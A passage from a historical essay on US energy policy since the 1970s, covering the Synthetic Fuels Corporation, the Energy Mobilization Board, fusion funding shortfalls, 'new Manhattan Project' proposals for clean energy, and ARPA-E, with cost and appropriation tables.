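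Ford wanted the government to finance the new plants itself. A document at the Ford Library describes one of his plans, which would have guaranteed loans for factories making the equivalent of about 350,000 barrels of oil a day from other materials. A much larger plan, the Energy Independence Authority of 1975, would have put $100 billion into energy projects that private investors would not finance alone. Congress passed neither plan while he was in office. In 1977, under President Jimmy Carter, Congress combined the research agency with about 50 other energy offices and programs to form the Department of Energy.

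The table shows oil imports over this period. The barrel figures come from the Department of Energy. The 1977 share comes from Skinner's *Measuring Dependence on Imported Oil*, an article for the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. The other two shares use the same official definition, net imports divided by consumption.

| Year | Net oil imports (million barrels a day) | Share of US oil consumption |
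|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 6.0 | about 35% |
| 1977 | 8.6 | 46.5% |
| 1980 | 6.4 | about 37% |

In 1980, the target year, the United States imported slightly more oil than when Nixon set the target, and in between it had imported over 40 percent more. Net imports of all kinds of energy fell slightly, from 12.6 quadrillion British thermal units (Btu, a measure of heat) in 1973 to 12.1 quadrillion in 1980, according to EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2009). They fell because American coal exports grew. The country also lacked the unused "potential" Nixon had spoken of. When the revolution in Iran disrupted supplies in 1979, drivers again waited in line for gasoline.

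### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Carter responded to that second shock with a plan to manufacture oil and gas. Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement* recounts that he proposed an $88 billion corporation to get private firms to produce 2.5 million barrels a day by 1990. He compared it to the wartime corporation that had produced synthetic rubber. The rubber program was a closer precedent than the atomic bomb because it also had to produce an industrial material in bulk. But the wartime government had made sure the rubber had a buyer.

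Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in the Energy Security Act, which Carter signed on June 30, 1980. The Congressional Research Service (1983) reported that its targets were a capacity of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Synthetic fuels here meant liquids and gas made from coal, tar sands and oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated.

Chemists already knew how to make these fuels. According to *Oil Shale* (Andrews, 2006), German scientists had developed ways to turn coal into gasoline before the Second World War, and the South African company Sasol later developed one of them further. Union Oil of California had run a shale plant in Colorado in the early 1960s that produced 800 barrels a day, but closed it after 18 months because of the cost. So the science was more advanced than cancer research had been in 1971, but nobody in America had built plants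 of the size Congress wanted, or shown that such plants could make fuel at a price anyone would pay.

The Corporation could lend money or agree to buy fuel, but it mainly used loan guarantees and price guarantees. With a loan guarantee, the government repays the lender if the company building the plant cannot. With a price guarantee, the government and the company agree on a price per barrel, and the government pays the difference whenever the market price is lower. A price guarantee costs the government nothing until the plant produces fuel, whereas a loan guarantee can cost it the whole loan even if the plant works.

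Companies proposed projects and the Corporation chose among them, whereas Groves had gone to DuPont and told it what to build. More than 90 groups responded to one request, and the Corporation rejected most of their proposals as too weak or immature. Hans Landsberg, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, thought the Corporation's managers saw themselves as investment bankers and spent their effort judging whether applicants were creditworthy.

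Landsberg's post-mortem for the institute, Resources' *The Death of Synfuels*, mainly criticizes the targets. The 1987 target required ten plants, each making 50,000 barrels a day. One plant of that size would have cost between $3.5 billion and $4.5 billion, and nobody had ever built one. He thought Congress should have asked the Corporation to learn which processes worked and what they cost, and that a production target "merely distorted the effort". An earlier article from the same institute, Resources' *Synfuels*, describes the Corporation as undecided between producing a lot quickly and trying a variety of technologies.

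The sums shrank at every stage. The first figure in the table is Landsberg's, and the others come from *Alternative Fuels* (1987), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Planned in 1980 | $88 billion |
| Made available to the Corporation | $16.5 billion |
| Left by 1985, after Congress had cut it | $7.9 billion |
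| Committed to projects when the Corporation closed | $1.7 billion |

The Corporation had committed less than 2 percent of the funding originally planned, and that was the maximum it might pay in the future. Its board was part of the trouble because it had no quorum until October 1981 and was without one again for much of 1984, after five of the seven directors resigned.

### What a barrel of shale oil cost

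In July 1981 the Department of Energy gave Union Oil a price guarantee of $42.50 a barrel for its second attempt in Colorado, at Parachute Creek. Total support was capped at $400 million, and the Corporation later took over the agreement. The guaranteed price was slightly below the 1980 market price. Union expected oil prices to keep rising and thought it would make a profit without ever collecting from the government.

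Union finished building the plant in September 1983 but could not get it to run. The equipment for cooling and removing the spent rock kept failing, and the company made more than 40 attempts to start up before it stopped in July 1985 to look for a solution. By the end of 1986 it had spent $961 million, about twice its 1981 budget. It began selling oil that December, after the world price had collapsed.

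The Treasury, which had inherited the contract, made its first payment in April 1987:

- The guaranteed price, adjusted for inflation, was $44.93 a barrel.
- The market price was $11.13.
- The government therefore paid the difference of $33.80 on each of 12,570 barrels, or about $425,000.

Taxpayers covered three-quarters of the price of each barrel. No refiner would have paid the full price, since ordinary crude oil cost a quarter as much. Andrews also points out that shale oil makes poor gasoline and is better suited to diesel and jet fuel, while American refineries were set up mainly to make gasoline.

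A rough calculation suggests that fixing the machinery would not have solved this. Had the plant run at its full design rate of 10,400 barrels a day, 330 days a year for 25 years, the $961 million would have come to about $11 a barrel. That equals the market price in the first payment, before any spending on mining, heating the rock or interest. The plant was managing at most 4,500 barrels a day.

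If the country had met its 1987 target of 500,000 barrels a day with guarantees like Union's, the top-up of $33.80 a barrel would have cost about $6.2 billion a year, more than three times everything the Corporation had committed when it closed. That top-up comes from the first payment, which covered a month when oil prices were near their lowest. At the March 1987 price of about $16 a barrel, the bill would still have been over $5 billion a year.

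In October 1985 the Corporation nevertheless offered Union another $500 million in guarantees, mostly to fit a new device that would burn the carbon left in the spent rock. Oil made with it would have had a guaranteed price of about $75 a barrel by early 1987. The Corporation justified the award partly with a forecast that oil would sell for $69 in 1996. Two private forecasting firms, whose figures GAO ran through the Corporation's model, expected $40 and $47. Even those forecasts were well above the $20 to $30 that crude sold for in the mid-1990s.

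Unocal, as the company was now called, closed the plant in 1991. It had received $114 million in price supports, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Unocal to Close Sole U.S. Commercial Oil Shale Plant*. By one count the plant had produced 4.6 million barrels by 1990, equal to nine days of national production at the rate Congress had set for 1987.

### A plant that worked and still failed

Parachute Creek had technical trouble as well as a price problem. The Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas, makes it easier to consider the two separately because its technology largely worked. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1985) reports that its owners, a partnership of five energy companies, finished it in December 1984, on schedule and under budget. By the following summer it was running at 72 percent of capacity, as planned for its first year. It still had faults, including sulfur-removal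 equipment that did not meet the state's pollution limits, but engineers had shown that they could build and run a large plant of this kind.

When the Department of Energy guaranteed the project's loan in January 1982, the partners expected their gas to sell for $15.48 per million Btu in 1990. By May 1985 they expected $4.47. A barrel of oil contains about 5.8 million Btu, so these prices were equivalent to oil at about $90 and $26 a barrel. The partners had forecast a profit of $2.2 billion for the years to 1996, but now they forecast a loss of $2.8 billion. They asked for help, and the Corporation offered up to $720 million in price guarantees if the department would ease the terms of the loan. The department refused because it did not think the plant could cover its costs even with that help. On August 1, 1985, the partners abandoned the project and left the government with $1.54 billion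 of debt.

This one loan was nearly as large as the Corporation's total commitments. The plant it financed could do what its designers had promised, but unlike Groves's plants, it had to sell what it made.

### Why the Corporation closed

Congress abolished the Corporation in December 1985, effective the following April. The Congressional Research Service attributes its end to lower energy prices, environmental problems, a lack of support from the Reagan administration and administrative difficulties. Lower prices look like the decisive cause. When Congress asked GAO in 1984 why companies kept dropping their projects, GAO answered that oil producers around the world had 8 to 10 million barrels a day of spare capacity and that prices had begun falling after early 1981. Exxon had already spent more than $1 billion of a planned $5 billion on the largest shale project when it closed the project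 on May 2, 1982, and laid off 2,200 workers.

The price of oil fell partly because energy policy had succeeded. High prices and conservation measures had reduced demand, and Reagan's lifting of controls let American producers charge the market price. A deep recession also cut demand. Anything that made foreign oil cheaper or less necessary weakened the case for a $45 substitute, so the synthetic fuel plants could make money only if much of the rest of the effort to reduce dependence went badly.

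Although Landsberg had criticized the Corporation, he thought it unwise to abolish it. He expected petroleum to become scarcer and more expensive, which would make the Corporation's experience useful. It had also supported at least one modest success, the Cool Water project in California, which generated electricity from coal gas and seemed to be running well. His view is reasonable for a small program of test plants. A 1981 Rand Corporation study, cited by GAO, found that the first plant of a new kind usually costs too much and produces too little, while later plants benefit from what was learned. But oil still sold for about $10 a barrel as late as 1998, so a program with large production commitments would have lost money for well over a decade. The earlier Resources article suggests that the Corporation's slow start may have been lucky, because building several large plants quickly could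 have left the government with enormous bills.

Outsiders could see this as it happened. The law required GAO to report on the Great Plains loan every six months, members of Congress sued over Union's second award, and GAO advised the Treasury to cancel that award if the company did not meet its terms. This scrutiny helped Congress stop paying for new projects while most of the money was still unspent, though it did not make the existing ones profitable.

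### The Energy Mobilization Board

Carter had wanted an Energy Mobilization Board alongside the Corporation to speed up agency approval of important energy projects. The board would have brought the energy program closer to the freedom from ordinary rules that Groves had.

The bill's summary, in Voteview's *Key Vote 96th Congress > House > Vote 1014*, describes a three-member board appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. The board would choose priority projects, excluding nuclear ones, and set a deadline for each decision the projects needed from a federal, state or local agency. If an agency missed its deadline, the board could make the decision itself. It could also suspend laws and rules that came into force after a project had begun. It could only recommend waiving older federal laws, and a waiver would need the president's support and a vote of both houses. No waiver could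 breach the main air quality standards or override state water rights.

In the White House statement *Energy Mobilization Board Legislation*, Carter's staff argued that the bill would reduce delays by preventing years of repeated lawsuits, cutting red tape and protecting projects from rules that changed halfway through. The Alaska pipeline supported their case, since litigation had held it up for more than three years.

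Environmental groups accepted faster procedures but opposed waiving the laws themselves. In November 1979 their allies in the House tried to remove the waivers from an earlier version of the bill and lost 153 to 250. The League of Conservation Voters, which opposed the bill, reports in *Energy Mobilization Board* (1980) that state and local governments and most conservatives joined the opposition to the final version because they objected to giving so much federal power to unelected officials. Others expected constitutional challenges that would cause still more delay. Opponents wore buttons saying EMB stood for "Even More Bureaucracy".

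The Board acting alone could suspend only laws newer than the project, so the League of Conservation Voters overstates the Board's power when it says the Board could have overridden federal, state and local laws that stood in the way. But the states did have a grievance, because a federal board could have made their decisions for them whenever they were late.

On June 27, 1980, the House voted 232 to 131 to send the bill back to committee, which killed it. Three days later Carter signed the act that created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. Congress had been willing to clear the way for one pipeline whose route and purpose it knew, but it would not give three officials the power to do the same for projects they would choose later.

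The defeat probably made little difference to synthetic fuels. Great Plains finished on time without the Board, and Union completed construction about two years after its award. Exxon abandoned its project because of the market. A board that sped up permits might have allowed more plants to be built before the price fell, which would have left taxpayers with more guarantees to honor.

### What lasted

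The energy policy of the 1970s as a whole has a better record than Project Independence. In 1975 Congress created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a government store of crude oil that presidents have drawn on in several crises since. The same law required new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, about double the 1974 average. It also extended price controls on oil, which kept fuel cheap even as Congress encouraged people to save it.

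Nixon's call helped shape the politics that produced these measures, and on a generous reading it deserves some credit for them. But neither was the kind of effort he had invoked. Fuel economy standards are regulation, and carmakers met them largely with smaller cars and existing engineering. The reserve is insurance for a country that expects to keep importing oil. Filling it added to imports, which have included oil for the reserve since 1977.

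The strongest claim for the period is that the United States did become a net energy exporter, in 2019. In December 2023 it exported 3.1 million barrels a day more petroleum than it imported, according to EIA's *Petroleum Trade*. The oil and gas behind this change came largely from shale, and the government began funding shale research in the 1970s.

"Shale" refers to two different resources here. At Parachute Creek, workers mined oil shale and heated it to turn its kerogen into oil, a technology that contributed nothing to the later boom. The boom came from drilling sideways into deep rock that already contained oil and gas and cracking it with high-pressure fluid. From 1976, the Energy Research and Development Administration, and then the Department of Energy, supported early work on extracting gas from such rock in the eastern states. A 1980 tax credit for unconventional fuels also helped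 the companies that kept trying. The federal research program was small, a minor part of energy policy, and had no production target. It was closer to what Landsberg wanted from the Corporation than to what Nixon had announced.

The timing also counts against the call. Net energy imports fell to 7.6 quadrillion Btu in 1985, while oil was expensive, and then climbed to 14.1 quadrillion in 1990, more than in 1973. BIC Magazine's *Imports made up 17% of U.S. energy supply in 2024*, which uses official figures, reports that imports kept growing as a share of the country's energy supply until they reached a record in 2006. Dependence mostly rose for a third of a century after Nixon's speech, and it fell for good only after private companies had made shale drilling profitable. Project Independence deserves some credit for the early research but not for the result, which came 39 years after its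 deadline by a route that nobody had planned in 1973.

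## Money authorized and money appropriated for fusion

Nixon promised energy independence by 1980 without saying how much the country would have to spend each year to achieve it. In 1976, by contrast, the officials who ran the government's fusion program published several possible dates for a working reactor and the yearly budgets needed to meet them. In 1980 Congress wrote a date from the later part of that range into law, but it never provided the budgets needed to meet it.

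Fusion, which powers the sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, whereas today's nuclear plants split heavy atoms. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. According to GAO's *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), the fuel must reach about 180 million degrees Fahrenheit, with about 300 trillion particles in each cubic centimeter, and stay confined for at least a second. Physicists measure success by the gain, which is the fusion power produced divided by the power used to heat the fuel. A gain of 1 is breakeven, but a machine at breakeven is far from a power plant. If it uses 100 megawatts to heat the fuel, fusion produces another 100. All 200 end up as heat, which a good steam plant would turn into about 80 megawatts of electricity, less than the heaters consume. Rowberg (2000),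 in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, puts the gain a working reactor needs at more than 10. A power plant must also make its own tritium, withstand years of bombardment by neutrons, run reliably and sell electricity at a price buyers will pay.

### Five paces, each with a price

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) left others to decide how badly the country needed fusion. It described five possible paces of work and estimated the cost of reaching a demonstration reactor at four of them.

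| Pace | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady research | Perhaps never | – |
| Moderately expanding | 2005 | 16.2 |
| Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| Maximum effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

Up to a point, going faster was cheaper, because the government would have to run the laboratories for fewer years.

The planners worked out the 1998 case in the most detail. They expected the first reactor to be a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds the hot fuel with magnetic fields. But they also budgeted for parallel approaches, including experimental power reactors of two designs before a single demonstration plant. Groves had skipped pilot plants, but the fusion planners wanted a series of ever larger machines, each depending on results from the one before. On their pessimistic path for the tokamak, the date slipped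 to 2005. If the physics turned out to be poor, they would stop and reassess, and they gave no date for that case.

### The Act of 1980

The Ford administration chose a slower pace than the 1998 target required. Congress wanted to move faster, and Representative Mike McCormack of Washington introduced a bill to do so. The Department of Energy argued that his first version was unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). By the time a revised bill passed, a senior official in the department's fusion office praised the consensus behind it. Carter (1980), in *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*, said there was "considerable confidence" that scientists could achieve controlled fusion.

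The main targets of the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* were to have an engineering device running by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. Congress found that progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers", and that a faster program would need budget increases of 25 percent in each of fiscal years 1982 and 1983 and a doubling within seven years, not counting inflation. But another section ordered more research wherever a lack of knowledge was holding fusion back.

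The Act mentions the doubling only in its findings. Its authorization clause covers only fiscal year 1981 and names no figure, referring instead to that year's general authorization law. Rowberg writes that later appropriations fell short of what the Act had authorized, but strictly speaking, the Act stated what its goal would cost without authorizing the larger budgets.

GAO calculated that the increases would have raised the budget from $394 million in 1981 to $493 million in 1982, $616 million in 1983 and $788 million in 1988. According to Rowberg's figures, Congress appropriated $456 million, $466 million and $335 million in those years, or 93, 76 and 43 percent of the targets. Adjusting the 1988 target for inflation raises it to about $1.03 billion, so the program received roughly a third of what the Act's sponsors had said it needed that year.

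Appropriations fell even further short of the 1976 plan. The next table converts Rowberg's appropriations into 1978 dollars, using the price index in the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's budget history, *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*. The 1980 figure for the 1998 plan is the sum of its construction, operating and equipment costs.

| Fiscal year | Plan for 2005 ($ million) | Plan for 1998 ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) | Appropriated as share of plan for 1998 |
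|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 325 | 79% |
| 1979 | 291 | 430 | 322 | 75% |
| 1980 | 329 | 521 | 300 | 58% |
| 1981 | 386 | 648 | 305 | 47% |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 332 | 44% |
| 1983 | 389 | 715 | 325 | 45% |
| 1984 | 413 | 648 | 316 | 49% |
| 1985 | 415 | 686 | 286 | 42% |
| 1986 | 506 | 794 | 242 | 31% |
| 1987 | 573 | 835 | 212 | 25% |
| 1988 | 572 | 879 | 198 | 23% |
| 1989 | 567 | 875 | 200 | 23% |
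| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 180 | 24% |

Over the 13 years, the program received about 40 percent of the money called for in the plan for a 1998 reactor. From 1980 on, it received less than the planners wanted even for a reactor in 2005. By the Princeton laboratory's figures, the government spent a total of about $6.6 billion in 1978 dollars on magnetic fusion from 1953 through 2000. The plan for a 1998 reactor needed $15.5 billion from 1978 on.

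Between fiscal years 1981 and 1990, presidents requested $4.03 billion for magnetic fusion and Congress appropriated $3.97 billion, or 99 percent. Most of the gap between the money authorized and the money appropriated arose before the presidents' requests reached the appropriations committees. For fiscal year 1983, the Department of Energy asked the White House budget office for $532 million, the president requested $444 million, and Congress provided $466 million. Members had voted overwhelmingly to double fusion funding, but they did not insist on it when the president's budgets left it out.

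Falling oil prices removed much of the urgency from energy research of every kind, including fusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018) shows federal spending on energy technology peaking at $8.6 billion in 1979 and falling to about $2 billion a year by the late 1990s, both in 2016 dollars. At first fusion did better than other energy technologies. Reagan's first budget cut the request for renewable energy by more than 60 percent but raised the one for fusion.

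### The machine that nobody switched on

The Act required the department to keep developing several designs so that it could choose the best. The tokamak's main rival was the magnetic mirror, a long tube with strong magnets at each end that reflect escaping particles back toward the middle. According to *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*, a history from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, the laboratory began building the Mirror Fusion Test Facility in 1977 and enlarged the design after good results from a smaller machine. The finished version had a vacuum vessel 58 meters long and the largest set of superconducting magnets in the world. It cost $372 million, more than anything the laboratory had built before.

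About 300 people attended the dedication of the Mirror Fusion Test Facility on February 21, 1986, and the Secretary of Energy sent his congratulations. The government shut the machine down the same day, according to Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility*, and nobody ever turned it on. *Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B)*, a status paper written during construction, had predicted that it would begin operating in 1988 and come close to the conditions for breakeven.

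The immediate cause was money. The administration's request for fusion fell from $483 million in fiscal year 1985 to $390 million in 1986, and the department could no longer afford two large programs. The mirror was also the weaker candidate. In 1976 the planners had expected mirror reactors to reach a gain of only 1.0 to 1.1 and wanted two or three times as much. *Fusion's $372-million mothball* (1987), an article in *Science*, cited budget restrictions as the cause and also reported controversy over the mirror program itself. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* says that the department preferred "more promising tokamak designs".

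Crash programs normally drop weaker approaches, but the Manhattan Project gave up the centrifuge only after it had failed in trials. The Livermore machine was built to test whether the enlarged design would fix the mirror's low gain, and the department closed it after paying for construction but before getting a result. Three years later, engineers were removing $11 million worth of its magnets to test materials for an international tokamak.

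### Was fusion starved, or was it harder than planned?

Fusion's supporters can fairly say that nobody tried the plan. By 1983 the department had dropped the engineering device and the demonstration plant, and intended to build one intermediate-size machine and leave the rest to industry. Industry representatives told GAO that companies would not commit large sums until somebody had built a prototype showing that fusion could be profitable, but the department had just dropped that step. The Act did not require even the demonstration plant to compete on price, so the program had no committed buyer.

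The cuts also led the department to halt construction of a facility in Washington State for testing how materials withstand fusion neutrons. The department's research director told GAO that the facility would have gathered the necessary data in three to five years, while the smaller machine that remained would need between 500 and 2,000 years. He wanted the facility, so he had a reason to make the difference look large. Even so, a program that meant to build a power plant by 2000 could not have done without the facility.

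But Congress was wrong to say in 1980 that technical barriers were not limiting progress. By 1983 scientists had come close to the required temperature in some machines, and to the required density and confinement time in others, but had never achieved all three together. Physicists knew that fusion worked, because it powers the sun and the hydrogen bomb, but they did not know whether a machine could hold the fuel well enough to be useful. The science was more ready than cancer research had been in 1971, but much less ready than the science behind the atomic bomb had been in December 1942.

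The government did pay for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, so it is a better test of this explanation than the machines nobody built. It cost $314 million and produced its first burst of hot fuel in December 1982, about a year and a half later than the 1976 planners had expected. The department expected it to reach breakeven in 1986, but it did not run on a full deuterium-tritium mixture until 1993. Its best result, in 1994, was 10.7 megawatts of fusion power, a gain of a little over 0.25. When Rowberg wrote in 2000, the best gain from any tokamak was about 0.6.

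Target dates had also slipped while funding was plentiful. Appropriations rose from $57 million in fiscal year 1974 to $312 million in 1977, but in 1974 officials postponed the demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s. In 1984, when the budget peaked in nominal dollars, the department told Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away.

### Two machines that did get the money

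Governments later paid for projects closer to the scale the planners had in mind. One is ITER, an international tokamak in southern France that grew out of talks between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The United States withdrew in 1998, rejoined in 2003, and signed the construction agreement with six partners in 2006. ITER's designers aim for a gain of 10, although the machine will not generate electricity. They originally planned to start it up in 2016. In 2024 the project's managers moved the start of research to 2034 and full operation with deuterium and tritium to 2039, after finding that sections of the vacuum vessel did not fit properly and that cooling pipes had cracked.

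ITER has cost well over €20 billion, so a shortage of money cannot be the whole reason it is late. But ITER is poor evidence of what a national program would have done, because each partner builds many of the components itself and nobody has anything like Groves's authority over the suppliers.

The National Ignition Facility at Livermore avoids that problem. It belongs to the nuclear weapons program, which uses it to study the physics of bombs without exploding them, so it has a government customer and a steadier budget. Federal spending on this kind of fusion, which uses lasers to crush a tiny fuel capsule, overtook spending on magnetic fusion in 1996. By 1999 it was $508 million against $230 million, according to PPPL. The laboratory finished the facility in 2009 at a cost of about $3.5 billion and aimed by 2012 to get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers delivered. The laboratory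 succeeded in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot. By April 2025 the best shot had produced 8.6 megajoules.

So a well-funded project with one owner and a single measurable goal took ten years longer than planned to pass breakeven. Because it used a different method from the tokamak, its delay can't simply be applied to the 1976 plan, but it suggests that the plan's pessimistic allowance of seven extra years may have been too short.

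Lack of money is enough to explain why the United States had no demonstration plant in 2000, since nobody had begun building one or the engineering device that was supposed to come before it. Even with the planned budgets, the program would probably have built that device in the 1990s, learned much sooner what was wrong with it, and still missed the 1998 target by a decade or more.

### Private money and another roadmap

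The official dates for fusion power kept changing. AIP's *Department of Energy FY94 Budget* (1993) reported that the department still expected a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by about 2040. Congress then cut the fusion budget by a third in fiscal year 1996 and told the department to concentrate on the underlying science. No demonstration plant existed anywhere by the end of 2025.

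By then private investors had taken up much of the effort. The Fusion Industry Association, the companies' trade body, counted about $9.8 billion raised by 53 companies up to mid-2025. That is more than the $8.9 billion the federal government spent on magnetic fusion through 2000, although a dollar bought far more in those earlier years. The best-funded company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is building a tokamak in Massachusetts. In 2025 it planned to start the machine in 2027 and run it past breakeven. Some companies also have customers, which the 1980 program lacked. Google has agreed to buy power from a plant Commonwealth plans in Virginia in the early 2030s, and Microsoft has a contract with another company, Helion, for electricity from 2028. No private company had reported reaching breakeven by the end of 2025.

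In October 2025 the Department of Energy published a roadmap for helping these companies put fusion power on the grid by the mid-2030s. The unsolved problems it lists include finding materials that can survive the neutrons and finding a way to make tritium, both of which were known in the 1970s. The roadmap does not commit the department to a level of funding, which it leaves to future appropriations. The successor to the magnetic fusion program received $790 million in fiscal year 2025, roughly 40 percent less than the original program received in 1984, after adjusting for inflation. Fusion is also one of the priorities of the Genesis Mission, the department's program of AI for science.

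The same month, a commission convened by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, called for a one-time federal investment of $10 billion to get ahead of China. The commission's chairs included a senator from each party. The $10 billion is more than twelve times the yearly fusion budget, but the 1976 plan for a reactor in 1998 would cost about $60 billion in today's money.

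## One slogan for many goals in clean energy and climate policy

Fusion research had a goal that physicists could measure. In 2008 Lamar Alexander, a Republican senator from Tennessee, proposed a new Manhattan Project to pursue seven goals, with fusion last on the list.

The phrase was already common among people who worked on energy. In *Why We Don't Want a Manhattan Project*, Kanellos remembered hearing it in early 2004 from Intel's chief executive, and a few months later from Steven Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who ran a national laboratory in Berkeley. Kanellos joked that he had heard it about 1,752 times. By 2008 the presidential candidates John McCain and Barack Obama had both used it.

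### Seven challenges, then ten

Alexander first called for a new Manhattan Project in May 2008, when gasoline was approaching $4 a gallon. He spoke at Oak Ridge, where the original project had enriched its uranium. He wanted a five-year project to put the country "firmly on the path to clean energy independence", which it would then reach within a generation. By independence he meant that no foreign supplier could hold the United States hostage. He repeated the call in the Senate in March 2019, this time as a Republican answer to climate change and to the Green New Deal, a much broader Democratic plan. *New Manhattan Project for Clean Energy* (Alexander, 2019) contains both speeches.

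| Subject | Challenge in 2008 | Challenge in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Make plug-in cars and trucks commonplace | More electric vehicles |
| Batteries | – | Better and cheaper batteries |
| Solar power | Match the cost of fossil fuels | 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for large plants |
| Carbon capture | Make it a reality at coal plants | Make it cheaper and find uses for the carbon |
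| Nuclear power | Reprocess and store waste safely | Build at least one advanced reactor |
| Natural gas | – | Burn it more efficiently |
| Biofuels | Match the cost of gasoline | – |
| Buildings | Make new buildings green | Greener buildings |
| Fusion | Provide energy from fusion | "Meaningful progress" |
| Computing | – | Stay first in the world |
| Research money | – | Double it |

He did not name a sum in 2008, but in 2019 he asked for another $6 billion a year to double the budget of the Department of Energy's Office of Science and its laboratories.

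A few of these items have a clear test, such as building a reactor within five years, but the project as a whole does not, because people could always disagree about whether a country is "firmly on the path". Its success would also be hard to judge because clean energy was already advancing without a new Manhattan Project. To show that five years was long enough, Alexander pointed out that in the previous five the number of electric vehicles had doubled and the cost of power from large solar plants had nearly halved.

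Alexander also argued that the original Manhattan Project had followed several tracks at once. Those tracks were parallel approaches to one bomb, so Groves could drop the centrifuge as long as another method worked. Alexander's challenges can't substitute for each other this way, since cheaper solar panels don't help dispose of nuclear waste. Some of them even compete. His list included better natural gas plants, yet he complained that reactors cost too much compared with gas. He put the cost of the two reactors under construction in Georgia at up to $27.5 billion, against less than $2 billion for gas plants producing the same power.

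Alexander admired the "centralized, gruff leadership" of Groves but did not say who should provide it. When he first raised the idea with Jeff Bingaman, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's energy committee, Bingaman said the country needed several mini-Manhattan Projects instead. Alexander agreed with him in *A New Manhattan Project for Clean Energy Independence*, the version of the Oak Ridge speech published in Issues in Science and Technology, and added that Congress doesn't do "comprehensive" well. That is a sensible view of Congress, but it abandons the Manhattan Project's single goal and single commander.

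### Which programs came from the calls

The best-known new agency of these years, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), came from a different request. In May 2005 Alexander and other members of Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how the country could stay competitive. The Academies' recommendations included an energy version of DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds risky research. Congress authorized ARPA-E in August 2007, nine months before the Oak Ridge speech.

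Congress then provided no money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency*, President George W. Bush's administration requested none for the following year and took no steps to open the agency. The agency received its first $415 million in 2009, including $400 million from the stimulus law passed to fight the recession. That October, Chu, by then Obama's energy secretary, announced the first $151 million in grants, four years after the recommendation, as AIP noted.

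The table, from the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), compares what the Academies had recommended with what Congress did.

| Fiscal year | Recommended ($ million) | Authorized ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 300 | – | – |
| 2008 | 500 | 300 | – |
| 2009 | 700 | No fixed sum | 415 |
| 2010 | 900 | No fixed sum | – |
| 2011 | 1,000 | 300 | 180 |
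| 2012 | 1,000 | 306 | 275 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 312 | 251 |
| 2014 | 1,000 | – | 280 |
| 2015 | 1,000 | – | 280 |
| 2016 | 1,000 | – | 291 |
| 2017 | 1,000 | – | 306 |

Over the whole period, ARPA-E received about $2.3 billion, a quarter of the $9.4 billion recommended. Its funding continued, though, and its annual budget had reached $460 million by fiscal year 2025.

ARPA-E's director has unusual freedom for a federal official, reporting directly to the energy secretary and able to hire scientists outside the civil service rules. Program directors normally serve three years, choose their own fields, and recommend ending projects that miss their milestones. In the first round, ARPA-E received 3,700 proposals and selected 37. These officials have real authority over a collection of small, speculative projects, but nobody at ARPA-E can order a factory built.

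The outcomes of these projects are harder to judge. *Advanced Research Projects Agency*, the Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal year 2027, reports that many former projects went on to win money from private investors, states or other federal programs. But the document is a request to Congress for funds, and further investment is only an early sign of success. Since 2019, the agency has also run a separate program for projects that had worked in the laboratory but still needed testing at a scale that would persuade investors.

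The slogan had more influence on the department's research hubs. Chu proposed eight hubs in 2009, and the department said it modeled them on the scientific management of the Manhattan Project and of Bell Laboratories, the telephone company laboratory that invented the transistor. Each hub would put scientists and engineers from many institutions under one director to work on one problem, with roughly $25 million a year for five years. Congress paid for three at first, on making fuel from sunlight, simulating reactors and saving energy in buildings. Hubs for batteries and for critical materials followed.

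At the Paris climate conference in November 2015, twenty countries launched Mission Innovation, a pledge to double their government spending on clean energy research within five years. For the United States, that meant going from $6.4 billion to $12.8 billion by fiscal year 2021. A group of British scientists and economists had called for a "Global Apollo Programme" that June, which probably helped build support, but the pledge came out of climate diplomacy. It did not authorize any US spending, which Congress still had to appropriate. The United States missed the target, and so did the members as a group.

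Alexander's 2019 call had one fairly direct result. He chaired the Senate subcommittee that wrote the department's budget, and that December Congress began funding a program to build advanced reactors with private companies. Neither of the two main reactors it chose was running by the end of 2025, so the program missed his five-year target. He also helped raise the Office of Science's budget while President Donald Trump was proposing cuts, but he had been doing that for years before the speech. The budget did not double, going from about $6.6 billion in fiscal year 2019 to $8.4 billion in 2026, counting money carried over from earlier years, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Inflation accounts for nearly all of the increase.

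### The battery hub

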